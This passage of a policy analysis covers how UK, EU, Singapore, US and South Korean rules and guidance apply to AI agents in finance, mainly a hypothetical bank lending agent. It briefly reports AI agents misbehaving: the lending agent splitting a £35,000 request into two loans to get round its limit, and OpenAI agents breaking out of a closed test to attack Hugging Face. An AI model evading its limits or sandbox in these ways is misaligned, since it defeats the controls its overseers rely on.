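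The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) sets out expectations for financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms. Most of its force comes from existing rules. The table also covers the October speech and draws on The Paypers and Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*.

| What the FCA said | Does it bind firms? |
|---|---|
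| A company may need authorisation if its agent provides payments, credit broking or financial advice | Yes, where the activity is regulated. Parliament sets the boundary |
| A firm and its senior managers remain responsible when a supplier provides the agent | Yes, under existing rules |
| Firms must avoid causing consumers foreseeable harm | Yes, under the Consumer Duty |
| Firms should understand an agent's autonomy and risks, and control them "in real time and in stress situations" | Not as a separate rule, but a firm that can't show this may struggle to prove that it met the existing ones |
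| Firms should consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs | No. The firm has to consider the question, but the FCA doesn't dictate the answer |
| Agents need continuous assurance | Not by itself. It describes how the FCA thinks firms should check agents |

The FCA can fine firms, ban individuals from regulated work and prosecute, but it would have to show a breach of an underlying requirement. None of these statements creates a specific duty to test an agent before release. The FCA does say it will assess agent services as they change over time, which fits the evidence better than a single check at launch. It also plans a policy sprint on agents and a framework that would cover how an agent proves its identity and what authority its user has given it.

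### Why test agents on real customers?

Most financial firms haven't yet given agents much freedom. The 2026 survey found that firms used them mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Travers Smith's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes existing governance rules as broadly adequate where a person remains in control, which it says is the usual arrangement at private capital firms. Some participants in the Turing workshop questioned whether teams of agents are useful enough to matter much in practice. If an agent only drafts a recommendation, many of the failures above would go no further than the person reviewing it.

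That protection depends on the person checking the system's suggestions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that people may start approving them automatically, and industry experts at the workshop said that recent systems run with less human supervision than before. A bank could require a person to approve every loan and still have an agent making the decisions in practice.

The case for live testing is also stronger for agents than for other AI systems, because agents will interact with other people's agents, which a laboratory can't fully reproduce. A live test with tight limits and close review lets a firm find problems caused by these interactions while few people are exposed.

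The result applies only to the agent the bank tested. If the bank later raises the agent's lending limit from £20,000 to £50,000, or half its applicants start sending their own agents, it will need to test again.

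## What does soft guidance add, and do firms act on it?

No UK financial rule specifically requires a bank to retest its AI agent after raising the agent's lending limit. A regulator can recommend retesting without writing a rule, and firms often treat such recommendations as more than advice. How much weight firms give them depends on who checks and what happens to firms that ignore them.

### How guidance gets its force

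Guidance has force mostly because supervisors can ask firms about it. Mondaq advises firms to compare their AI policies with the FCA's October document and make sure they can explain their approach to the regulator.

A rough calculation shows why it matters that a supervisor might ask whether a bank follows the guidance. Suppose following it would cost the bank £300,000 a year and cut its yearly chance of a serious AI failure from 5% to 1%. If a failure costs the bank £3 million, the guidance saves it 4% × £3 million, or £120,000 a year on average, so ignoring it is cheaper. If there is also a 30% chance each year that a supervisor notices the gap and makes the bank fix it in a hurry, at an extra cost of £1 million, ignoring the guidance costs another £300,000 a year on average, and following it becomes cheaper. These figures leave out customers' losses, so a regulator may want the bank to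 follow the guidance even when ignoring it is cheaper for the bank.

Guidance can also protect a firm. Under the FCA's general policy, a firm that follows formal guidance in the circumstances it was written for can expect the FCA to treat it as having complied with the relevant rule. The October examples probably offer less protection because, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the FCA presents them as illustrations that don't replace a firm's own judgement.

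Courts can also give guidance some weight. A customer who sues a bank for negligence has to show that it didn't take reasonable care, and a published standard is useful evidence of what a careful bank would have done. Neither the standard nor common practice is conclusive. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two barges sank in a storm while being towed by tugboats that had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tugboat owners didn't supply radios, but the court still held the owners of these tugboats liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. By the same reasoning, a bank couldn't safely defend itself by showing that other banks had ignored the guidance too.

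Contracts can turn advice into an obligation. The FCA recommends that firms consider negotiating a right to advance notice of model updates that might disrupt their business, according to Mondaq. If a lender gets that clause, its AI supplier has a legal duty to warn it. A small lender may not have the bargaining power to get one from a large AI company.

Guidance can also become more prescriptive in practice than regulators intended. American bank regulators issued guidance on model risk in 2011, and banks responded by spending heavily on regular validation, documentation and new internal structures, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Industry feedback and comments from one of the regulators suggested that this had happened here, especially for small community banks. The banks' response is good evidence that firms act on guidance when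 supervisors care about it. But a small bank that feels obliged to follow every line loses the flexibility that guidance is meant to give it.

UK firms disagree about whether they want more soft guidance. When the FCA asked for views on AI in retail finance, some members of TheCityUK, an industry body, wanted non-binding examples of how the rules apply to particular uses. Others wanted the FCA to clarify the rules only where there was evidence of a problem, and some feared that clarifications would become binding in practice.

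### Model-risk principles for UK banks

The most established UK document is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023), a supervisory statement on model risk, which is the risk of losses or bad decisions from wrong or misused models. It took effect in May 2024, and its five principles cover most of a model's life.

Under the first principle, the bank would list its lending agent in an inventory of models and rate how risky it is. The second concerns governance, so the board would approve the overall framework and a senior manager would be accountable for it. The third covers development, implementation and use, including testing and the choice of data. Under the fourth, people who didn't build the agent would validate it and keep reviewing its performance. The fifth covers ways to handle a model's known weaknesses, such as restricting its use or adjusting its results.

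The Authority wrote these principles with conventional models in mind, but its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative results, so a language model can qualify. When banks assess a complex model, they may also need to consider how well it can be explained and whether the data or the designers have introduced bias. The principles are harder to apply to the agent's actions, because a validator can compare a credit score with what later happened to the loan but has no similar way to check whether the agent should have split one application into two.

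Although a supervisory statement isn't a rule, the Authority expects each bank to assess itself against the principles, plan how to fix any shortcomings, and supply the assessment if asked. A supervisor can therefore compare what the bank promised with what it has done, and can use binding risk management rules if the gap is serious. Banks don't normally publish these assessments, so outsiders can't easily judge how many banks meet the principles.

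The statement also applies only to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Many smaller lenders don't have that permission, so they could run the same lending agent without being covered by the statement.

### Singapore's two documents

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, including agents. The Authority expects boards to oversee AI risks and firms to control them throughout a system's life, with measures such as testing, human oversight, monitoring and change management (The Business Times, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026). A firm remains accountable for AI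 it buys. If it can't reduce the risks of a supplier's system to a level it accepts, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing that system.

Each firm must also keep an inventory that records, among other things, each AI system's approved uses, its training data and who is accountable for it, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). The Authority singles out credit decisions and insurance underwriting as uses that need more scrutiny for bias. A firm that uses AI only to proofread emails or summarise internal meetings needs just a basic policy, such as a ban on entering confidential information. The Authority added this clarification after firms asked for it, and it is a fair example of how guidance can fit different circumstances without a long list of legal exemptions.

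Under the Authority's general policy, a firm that breaks one of these guidelines commits no offence and faces no civil penalty, but how well it follows them can affect the Authority's assessment of the firm's risk. A bank with a poor assessment can expect more attention from its supervisor.

Singapore's guidelines have not arrived especially quickly. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) built its proposal partly on a 2024 review of how banks used AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, the parts on oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027, and the parts on lifecycle controls and staff capabilities follow in October 2028, four years after the review. In the meantime, firms have had some practical help from a handbook with case studies, published in March 2026, which 24 banks, insurers and other companies worked on with the Authority. The FCA moved faster, promising its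 examples in March 2026 and publishing them that October, but it was only describing good practice and gave firms no deadline to build anything.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which writes AI governance frameworks for the whole economy, published one for agents in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and data before using it, decide which actions need a person's approval, test the agent and release it gradually, and tell users what it can do. For the lending agent, that might mean no access to other customers' files and a human decision on any loan above £20,000. The framework is voluntary, consistent with the national preference for guidance over a single binding AI law that Yee (2026) describes in *Singapore's Digital & AI Governance*. The financial regulator plans to consult in 2027 on what else financial firms need for agents.

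### US guidance that leaves out the newest AI

American regulators had a chance to cover the same ground when they replaced their 2011 guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the new version on 17 April 2026 in *Model Risk Management* (2026). It issued the guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

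Orrick describes the new guidance as shorter and more principles-based, with a narrower definition of a model. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, the technology that banks are now adopting fastest, because the OCC considers such models "novel and rapidly evolving". On the same day, the OCC withdrew several older documents, including its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

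If an American bank used the lending agent with a conventional credit score, the guidance would normally cover the score but not the agent that reads it and decides whether to act on it. The agent may create most of the new risk. In the UK survey, generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin, so a similar exclusion in the UK would leave out more than half of those systems.

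American banks still have to control these systems. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells products in this area, quotes the regulators as leaving each bank to decide, through its own risk management and governance, the right controls for whatever the guidance excludes. KPMG (2026) adds that supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, but will if poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

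Commentators disagree about whether the exclusion helps. A piece in American Banker (2026) complains that it leaves bankers to sort out the hardest questions alone. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor welcomes it for removing uncertainty and making it easier for banks to innovate. The second view has some merit, because validation methods designed for a stable statistical model could be a poor fit for an agent whose supplier changes it every few months. But a bank that knows this document doesn't apply to its agent is still uncertain about what would satisfy a supervisor after the agent makes a costly mistake.

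The regulators plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones, and this may eventually lead to new guidance. They took 15 years to replace the old guidance, and the new version was already out of date when it was published, even though one of the main arguments for guidance is that it is easy to revise.

### From optional advice to enforced expectation

The table lists these documents roughly from weakest to strongest. It also includes the twelve sound practices that the Financial Stability Board published in 2026. The Board has no legal power over firms and depends on national authorities to implement its work.

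| Document | Who checks? | What happens to a bank that ignores it? |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board's sound practices | Nobody directly | Nothing, unless its own regulator adopts them |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Nobody directly | Nothing by itself, but other laws still apply |
| Revised US model-risk guidance | Bank supervisors, though not for generative or agentic AI | No criticism for that alone |
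| FCA's good and poor practice | FCA supervisors | No breach by itself, but the bank may struggle to show that it met existing rules |
| Singapore's financial guidelines | The Monetary Authority, in stages from October 2027 | No penalty by itself, but possibly a worse risk assessment |
| SS1/23 | Prudential Regulation Authority supervisors | Pressure to fix the gap, and possible action under binding rules |

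A document's place in the table can change. The 2011 American guidance would have been near the bottom row for much of the time it was in use, and its replacement is two or three rows higher because the regulators said they would treat it differently. The FCA's examples could move down if supervisors start asking every firm about them.

### What firms say and what supervisors found

The FCA's October document is the most useful evidence on what UK firms do, but it mixes what the regulator can observe with what firms report. The FCA drew on its supervisory work and its testing schemes, which let its staff look at what firms are doing. It also drew on discussions with industry and an online survey asking firms what they thought was working well, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

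Some findings are unflattering enough that firms are unlikely to have invented them. National Law Review reports that some firms accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them. Others built a product around a single model with no workable alternative, and one had to redesign its product when the supplier retired the model. Another firm had designed its service to work with more than one supplier. The Paypers (2026) reports that many firms were still investing too little in governance, and that some didn't adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. But one firm had an independent ethics panel review proposed uses of AI, and another kept an up-to-date list of signs that a customer using a chatbot might need help from a person.

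The FCA also warned that manual review, a safeguard many firms rely on, can falsely reassure them while faults in the model or its governance remain, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). If the bank's staff keep correcting the same mistake by the lending agent, the bank should fix the agent rather than depend on tired people to catch the mistake every time.

The findings mostly concern "some" or "many" firms, so they don't show how common each failing is. Davidson (2026), in *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, reports that the FCA detected failings at more than 200 companies and that lawyers expect supervision and enforcement to follow. Lawyers are paid to advise firms on such matters, and the FCA has not announced a crackdown.

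The FCA's findings on suppliers agree with the 2026 survey, in which firms admitted relying heavily on suppliers' assurances. Firms had little reason to exaggerate this reliance, but their positive reports deserve more caution. In September 2026, the FCA published a page on advanced AI and cybersecurity that summarises what firms told it, including that better models were helping them find and analyse weaknesses. The page introduces no rules, guidance or expectations (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The page is decent evidence of what firms believe, but not of how much safer they have become.

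The FCA gathered this evidence before publishing the October guidance, so it doesn't show whether firms act on that guidance. It does show that existing duties hadn't been enough to make every firm test its AI properly, even though firms were already responsible for outsourced services and for customers' outcomes. More specific guidance might help firms that didn't understand what those duties meant for AI. It would do less for firms that understood but decided not to pay for testing. To tell the two groups apart, the FCA would need to revisit the same firms in a year or so and see what had changed.

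Large firms are the most likely to respond, because supervisors can give them regular attention. The ten respondents with the most AI had 62% of all the high-materiality systems in the survey, so a supervisor could cover much of the important activity by questioning ten firms. Supervisors can't give small firms the same attention. The FCA is due to take on anti-money-laundering supervision of 60,000 firms in 2028, and it can't question each of them about AI every year. If the chance that a supervisor notices the gap falls from 30% to 2% in the earlier calculation, ignoring the guidance costs a firm £140,000 a year on average, which is less than following it would cost.

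### What guidance can do about each risk

Guidance can reduce systemic risk if it persuades firms to plan for losing an AI supplier. But ten lenders that follow the same advice separately may all choose the same backup, and no lender could tell from its own plan that the others had done so. If their shared main model failed, they would all switch to the backup at once, and it might not cope with the extra demand.

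The inventories may be more valuable. If every lender records which model and version it uses, and for what, a regulator can use the lists to count how many lenders would fail together because they rely on the same model. The FCA now encourages firms to keep inventories of their agents, and Singapore's regulator expects inventories of all AI. But firms would need to record the same details in the same format, and a regulator would have to collect them. If inventories are voluntary, the least careful firms will also be missing.

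Guidance is a sensible place to publish worked examples of a good bias test, including how many applicants it needs and which groups to compare. A regulator can revise these examples when researchers find a better method, much more easily than a statute can be amended. Guidance could also specify which measure of fairness a bank should use for a particular product, such as unsecured loans.

However, the bank may never feel the consequences of ignoring advice on bias, because it doesn't find out which rejected applicants would have repaid. A firm that takes the guidance seriously only after something goes wrong might therefore never act on it.

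The case for guidance is strongest for AI agents. Their failures are usually easier to notice, since money moves or a customer complains, and the technology changes so quickly that a detailed rule could soon be out of date. Singapore's framework already covers limits on tools, human approval and gradual release, which are close to the controls that the experiments on agents support. But a bank can still give its agent full access to the payment system without any of these controls, and a supervisor may not find out until the agent has sent money to the wrong people.

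## What do binding duties require at each stage of an AI system's life?

Under the EU AI Act, a bank that wants to connect a lending agent to its payment system will have to assess the risks, test the agent, document both, and answer to an authority that can fine it. The Act also covers firms outside the EU, including those in the UK, if people use their AI systems' output in the EU. If a UK bank with a lending agent also lends to customers in Ireland, the Act applies to that lending. The article numbers in this section follow Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act as the EU amended it in July 2026.

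### What applies now and what the EU postponed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties on high-risk AI were due to start. The duties for credit assessment will now start on 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) explains the delay by saying that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

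| Start date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, and a duty to support AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring |
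| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

These dates come from the Official Journal, Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* and Cobalt. In December 2026, the Act requires fairly little of the lending agent because the high-risk duties don't apply for another year. Customers who deal with the agent directly must know that it is an AI system, unless that is obvious, and the bank must help its staff learn about AI.

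Some agents may escape those duties for much longer. Article 111(2) exempts a high-risk system already on the market or in use when the duties start, unless its design later changes significantly. If the bank launches its agent in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, it could run the agent for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, all of which would apply if it launched in January 2028. This gives firms a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements. The exemption may not last long for an agent whose supplier keeps replacing the underlying model, but it is unclear when a new model counts as a significant design change.

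### Who is responsible for the lending agent?

Annex III covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score, unless it is used to detect fraud. Article 6(3) exempts systems on the list that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do a narrow procedural task. A tool that sorts incoming bank statements might be exempt, though its provider would have to document why and register the tool. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which includes using personal data to evaluate someone's finances automatically. The lending agent does this, so it is high-risk.

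Most of the duties fall on the provider. The bank is only the deployer of the AI company's model, but it is probably both the provider and the deployer of the lending agent, because it built the agent by adding instructions and tools to a general-purpose model and puts it into service under its own name. If the bank had bought a finished lending agent, the seller would be the provider, unless the bank put its own name on the product or substantially modified it (Article 25).

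The bank will need the AI company's help to meet these duties. Article 25(4) requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access the bank will get. When a customer turns a general-purpose AI system into a high-risk one, Article 25(2) also requires the original provider to supply documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing. The provider is exempt from the Article 25(2) duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

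According to *Regulating AI Agents*, draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would treat a general-purpose AI system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the company's other materials suggested that the system could be used for a high-risk purpose such as lending.

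### The duties from design to retirement

| Stage | Main duty | Article | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Identify and reduce risks, and make human oversight possible | 9, 14 | Provider |
| Data | Use relevant and representative data, and look for bias | 10 | Provider |
| Development | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs | 11, 12 | Provider |
| Testing | Test against measures and thresholds set in advance, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness | 9, 15 | Provider |
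| Release | Assess conformity, sign a declaration and register the system | 43, 47, 49 | Provider |
| Release | Assess the effect on fundamental rights | 27 | Deployer |
| Monitoring | Review performance and report serious incidents | 72, 73 | Provider |
| Monitoring | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers and keep logs | 26 | Deployer |
| Change | Repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification | 43 | Provider |
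| Retirement | Keep the technical documentation until ten years after release | 18 | Provider |

The maximum fine for most breaches of these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. For a large company the higher figure applies, so a bank with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The maximum is €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information, and €35 million or 7% for using AI in a way the Act bans.

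Article 9 requires the provider, here the bank, to manage risk throughout the system's life. The bank must consider both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and update its analysis with what it learns after release. It must also choose its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing, so it can't decide what counts as a pass after seeing the results. But the bank chooses the thresholds itself. If it tolerates an unauthorised payment in 1 in 100 applications instead of 1 in 1,000, it needs only about 300 runs without one to show that its agent passes, instead of 3,000. The threshold must be appropriate to the agent's purpose, and an authority could later disagree with the bank about what is appropriate.

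Under Article 14, the people who oversee the agent must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves strangely, override its decisions and stop it. The design must also help them remember how easily people trust automated recommendations. A stop button is of limited use if the agent approves a loan and sends the money within seconds, so the bank would probably also need to delay large payments until a person has looked at them.

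Logs would help the bank reconstruct what went wrong. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for lending, since many defaults happen later than that. The Act requires banks to keep these logs with their other financial records, which national or EU law may require them to keep for longer.

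The Act covers retirement in the least detail. Article 20 requires a provider to correct, disable or withdraw a system that breaks the rules, but the Act doesn't set out a procedure for closing down one that has become obsolete. The bank must keep the technical documentation for ten years after release, a period that could end well before the last customer repays a 25-year mortgage.

### The bank checks its own agent

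A conformity assessment checks that a system meets the Act's requirements before anyone sells or uses it. For credit scoring, Article 43(2) requires "internal control", in which the provider does the assessment without an outside body.

Internal control has three steps, set out in Annex VI. The bank checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, reviews its technical documentation to see whether the agent complies, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan for the agent match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies a digital version of the CE mark found on toys and electrical goods, and registers the agent in an EU database. No authority has to approve the agent before the bank starts using it.

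The duty is binding, but the bank still decides which tests to run, which thresholds to use and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The objection that companies are too lenient with themselves in voluntary testing therefore largely applies here too.

The legal duty still adds a good deal, because a bank can't skip the assessment and takes legal responsibility for the result by signing the declaration. An authority can demand the documentation and logs and compare them with what the agent did. A bank that tested carelessly would leave written evidence of it, which gives it a reason to test properly even if nobody checks at the time. That reason is stronger if authorities ask for the records often.

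The Act requires outside assessment in some other cases. Providers of certain biometric systems must have them assessed by an independent organisation, called a notified body, if they don't fully apply official technical standards. The Commission can extend outside assessment to credit scoring without a new law, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

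The EU also lets banks meet some of the duties through the financial rules they already follow. The Act treats a bank that complies with EU rules on internal governance as having met the deployer's duty to monitor (Article 26(5)) and most of the requirements for a quality management system (Article 17(4)). The bank must still carry out the risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting that the Act requires. The EU therefore relies on existing financial regulation for part of the lifecycle, much as the FCA does.

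The binding regime includes a voluntary testing scheme. Each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which a company tests AI with advice from an authority. The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues trace the idea to a sandbox the FCA opened in 2016 and break the process into 29 activities, from advice before a company applies to monitoring after it leaves. The company stays liable for any harm. It gets a report it can use as evidence in a later audit but, as in AI Live Testing, no certificate.

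### After release

Before the bank first uses the agent on customers, it must assess how the agent could affect their fundamental rights. Article 27 imposes this duty on few private companies, but it includes those that use AI for credit scoring. The bank describes how and how often it will use the agent, which groups the agent might affect, how it might harm them, who will oversee it, and how customers can complain. It then sends the results to the authority. The assessment is useful, but it doesn't require the bank to measure anything. The bank could correctly name people with short credit histories as a group at risk without finding out how many of them the agent wrongly rejects.

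The bank must tell applicants when it uses a high-risk AI system to make or help make a decision about them. According to Eduverse, people can also get an explanation of an individual decision and complain to the authority. These rights might help the bank find errors, since rejected applicants have more reason than its staff to question a decision.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after release. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for monitoring plans, but the Digital Omnibus replaced it with guidance due by September 2027 and a voluntary template. Firms can now design a plan that suits them, but authorities will find it harder to compare results across lenders.

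Providers must report serious incidents to the authority, normally within 15 days of learning about them. An incident is serious if it causes death or serious harm to health, seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, breaches EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or seriously harms property or the environment. Unlawful discrimination by the lending agent would count. The £35,000 request that the agent split into two loans probably wouldn't, because the customer got the money they wanted and nobody's rights were breached. The EU's rules also leave out near misses, which the FCA plans to include in its incident reporting.

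If the bank later raises the agent's lending limit from £20,000 to £50,000, it has to decide whether this is a substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change not foreseen in the original assessment that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A bank that had planned and assessed the higher limit from the start wouldn't need to repeat the assessment. A new version of the underlying model is harder to classify. The bank may not know enough about what changed to tell whether the agent still complies, so it would have to test the agent again to find out whether it needs a new assessment.

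### Separate duties for the underlying model

Providers of general-purpose AI models have their own duties, which already apply. They must document how they trained and tested each model, and give companies that build on it enough information to understand what it can and can't do (Article 53).

Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate models trained with fewer. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model is an exception. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft or attack (Article 55).

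A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, a company that follows the code must always assess four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for other systemic risks that its model's abilities could create. The tests must bring out what the model can do when it has tools and works as an agent, and independent evaluators play a key role. The company sorts the risks into tiers, adds a safety margin for what its tests may have missed, and must restrict or withhold the model if the risk is unacceptable.

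This is close to what the leading developers' own safety frameworks promise. The main difference is that the duties are legally binding. A company that rejects the code must still meet them in another way, so it can't escape them by rewriting its framework.

A company that follows the code has good evidence that it complies with the law, but no guarantee. According to the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, in the Official Journal of the European Union, providers may rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate, but only official standards create a presumption of conformity. Under such a presumption, an authority treats a company as complying unless there is evidence otherwise. *Regulating AI Agents* describes the code as creating this presumption, but the preamble explicitly rejects that and is more authoritative.

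Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply. In July, the Commission's AI Office also gained powers over AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model. It can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that refuse to cooperate.

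Two authorities will divide supervision of the lending agent. The AI Office supervises the model, while under the Act national financial supervisors oversee a bank's own AI. If the agent starts to make unauthorised payments, the financial supervisor can question the bank but may need the AI Office to find out whether the model is at fault. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that this division could delay intervention.

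### Do the duties address systemic risk and bias?

The high-risk duties do little about systemic risk in finance. Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and only those the provider can reasonably reduce through design or better information. Ten lenders that share a model could all comply and still cut off the same borrowers at the same time.

The duties on the underlying model help somewhat more. If all ten lenders use a large general-purpose model, its provider has to test it and report serious incidents, which could reveal a fault that affects them all. But those duties don't cover a modest credit-scoring model. The Act's record-keeping requirements may do the most for financial stability, because financial supervisors will be able to request documentation and logs from each lender and look for shared models, though the Act doesn't require them to.

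The Act's duties are much better suited to bias. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for possible bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. Where appropriate, the instructions for a system must state how well it performs for particular groups, so a bank that buys a finished product should learn more from them than from a supplier's general assurances.

The Act also addresses the problem that a bank may not know its applicants' ethnicity. Since July 2026, Article 4a has let more kinds of companies, including deployers of high-risk systems, use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. They can do this only if other data, such as artificial records, wouldn't work, and they must protect the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

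These safeguards can make testing harder. A company that relies on Article 4a can't pass the sensitive data to anyone else, which makes it harder for small lenders to combine their records into a large enough sample. They might be able to share totals for each group, but a researcher would then have less information to explain a gap between groups. A bank that deletes the data after fixing one version of its agent may have to collect it again to test the next.

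Article 10 also does not specify which measure of bias to use or how many applicants to test, so a bank can still choose the measure that makes its agent look least biased. Official standards may eventually settle some of this, but the EU is still waiting for them.

### Where the Act fits agents badly

EU legislators proposed the Act in 2021, before AI agents were in wide use. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act rests on three assumptions that agents undermine: that a system has clear boundaries when it is released, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the supply chain has a distinct role.

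The argument is most convincing on Article 15, which requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and consistent performance. Accuracy makes sense for a credit score, because the bank can see who repays, but less sense for an agent that has to balance several goals. For example, people can reasonably disagree about how an agent should allocate scarce housing assistance. The lending agent has a similar problem when it weighs speed against caution.

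An agent can also do well in one setting and badly in another, so an accuracy figure from the first can be a poor guide to its performance in the second. When Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending business, the first version lost money. An improved version, with a second agent as its chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

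*Regulating AI Agents* also doubts that human oversight suits systems meant to work largely without people. If the bank requires a person to approve every step, it loses most of the benefit of having an agent, but otherwise the overseer may learn about a mistake only after the money has gone.

I think the paper is right about general-purpose assistants, but the lending agent fits the Act better than most agents do. It has one purpose, a known set of tools and an owner who can limit its permissions. Several provisions also address agents' behaviour, even though legislators weren't thinking mainly of agents. Foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems, Article 15 requires resilience to errors arising from it, and post-market monitoring must analyse it where relevant. A bank that took these provisions seriously would test its agent against customers' agents and keep testing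 after release.

The wording leaves too much to the bank's judgment. A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible", and its accuracy must be "appropriate". Without official standards, the bank has to interpret these words much as it would interpret "good outcomes" under the Consumer Duty, and it has more documents to write.

The Act also has a gap before release. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing unless it takes place in real-world conditions. A bank that tries its agent on real customers can't use this exemption. But when an agent breaks out of what was meant to be a closed test, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, it is unclear whether the test took place in real-world conditions.

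### Binding duties elsewhere

Laws in California and New York cover only the developers of the most capable models, so neither would apply to the bank. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any major change within 30 days. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires reports within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Companies still write most of their own safety promises under both laws, but the laws make it harder to abandon those promises quietly.

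South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. It treats loan screening as "high-impact" AI and requires risk management, human oversight, documentation and explanations. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large bank could easily pay the maximum, so the law will probably depend more on supervision and reputation than on fines.

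## What has happened where such duties are binding?

Nobody knows yet how lenders will respond to the EU's postponed high-risk duties, and South Korea's law is too new to judge. The evidence therefore has to come from older laws that share some features with the AI Act.

New York City's law on hiring tools is the closest match for bias testing. It makes companies test software that helps decide who gets a job, but it covers only one city and one narrow kind of test. The EU's Digital Services Act makes large online platforms assess their own risks, much as the AI Act will make the bank assess its lending agent, but it also requires an outside audit and covers different harms, such as illegal content. US medical device rules provide the best evidence on checks before sale and monitoring afterwards, although a government agency makes the first check. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation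 (GDPR) is useful mainly as evidence on costs, which economists have had years to measure.

A law of this kind can lead firms to comply, for instance by publishing an audit. It can also lead them to change what they do, perhaps by dropping a biased tool, and fewer people may be harmed as a result. Achieving one of these outcomes doesn't guarantee the next. Most research has measured compliance, because it is the easiest to observe from outside.

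### What New York requires of employers

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring and promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the duties of employers that use such software. They must hire an independent auditor to test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the software. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

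Unlike the AI Act, the law specifies a measure of bias. The auditor works out how often the tool selects people from each sex and racial group, then calculates:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

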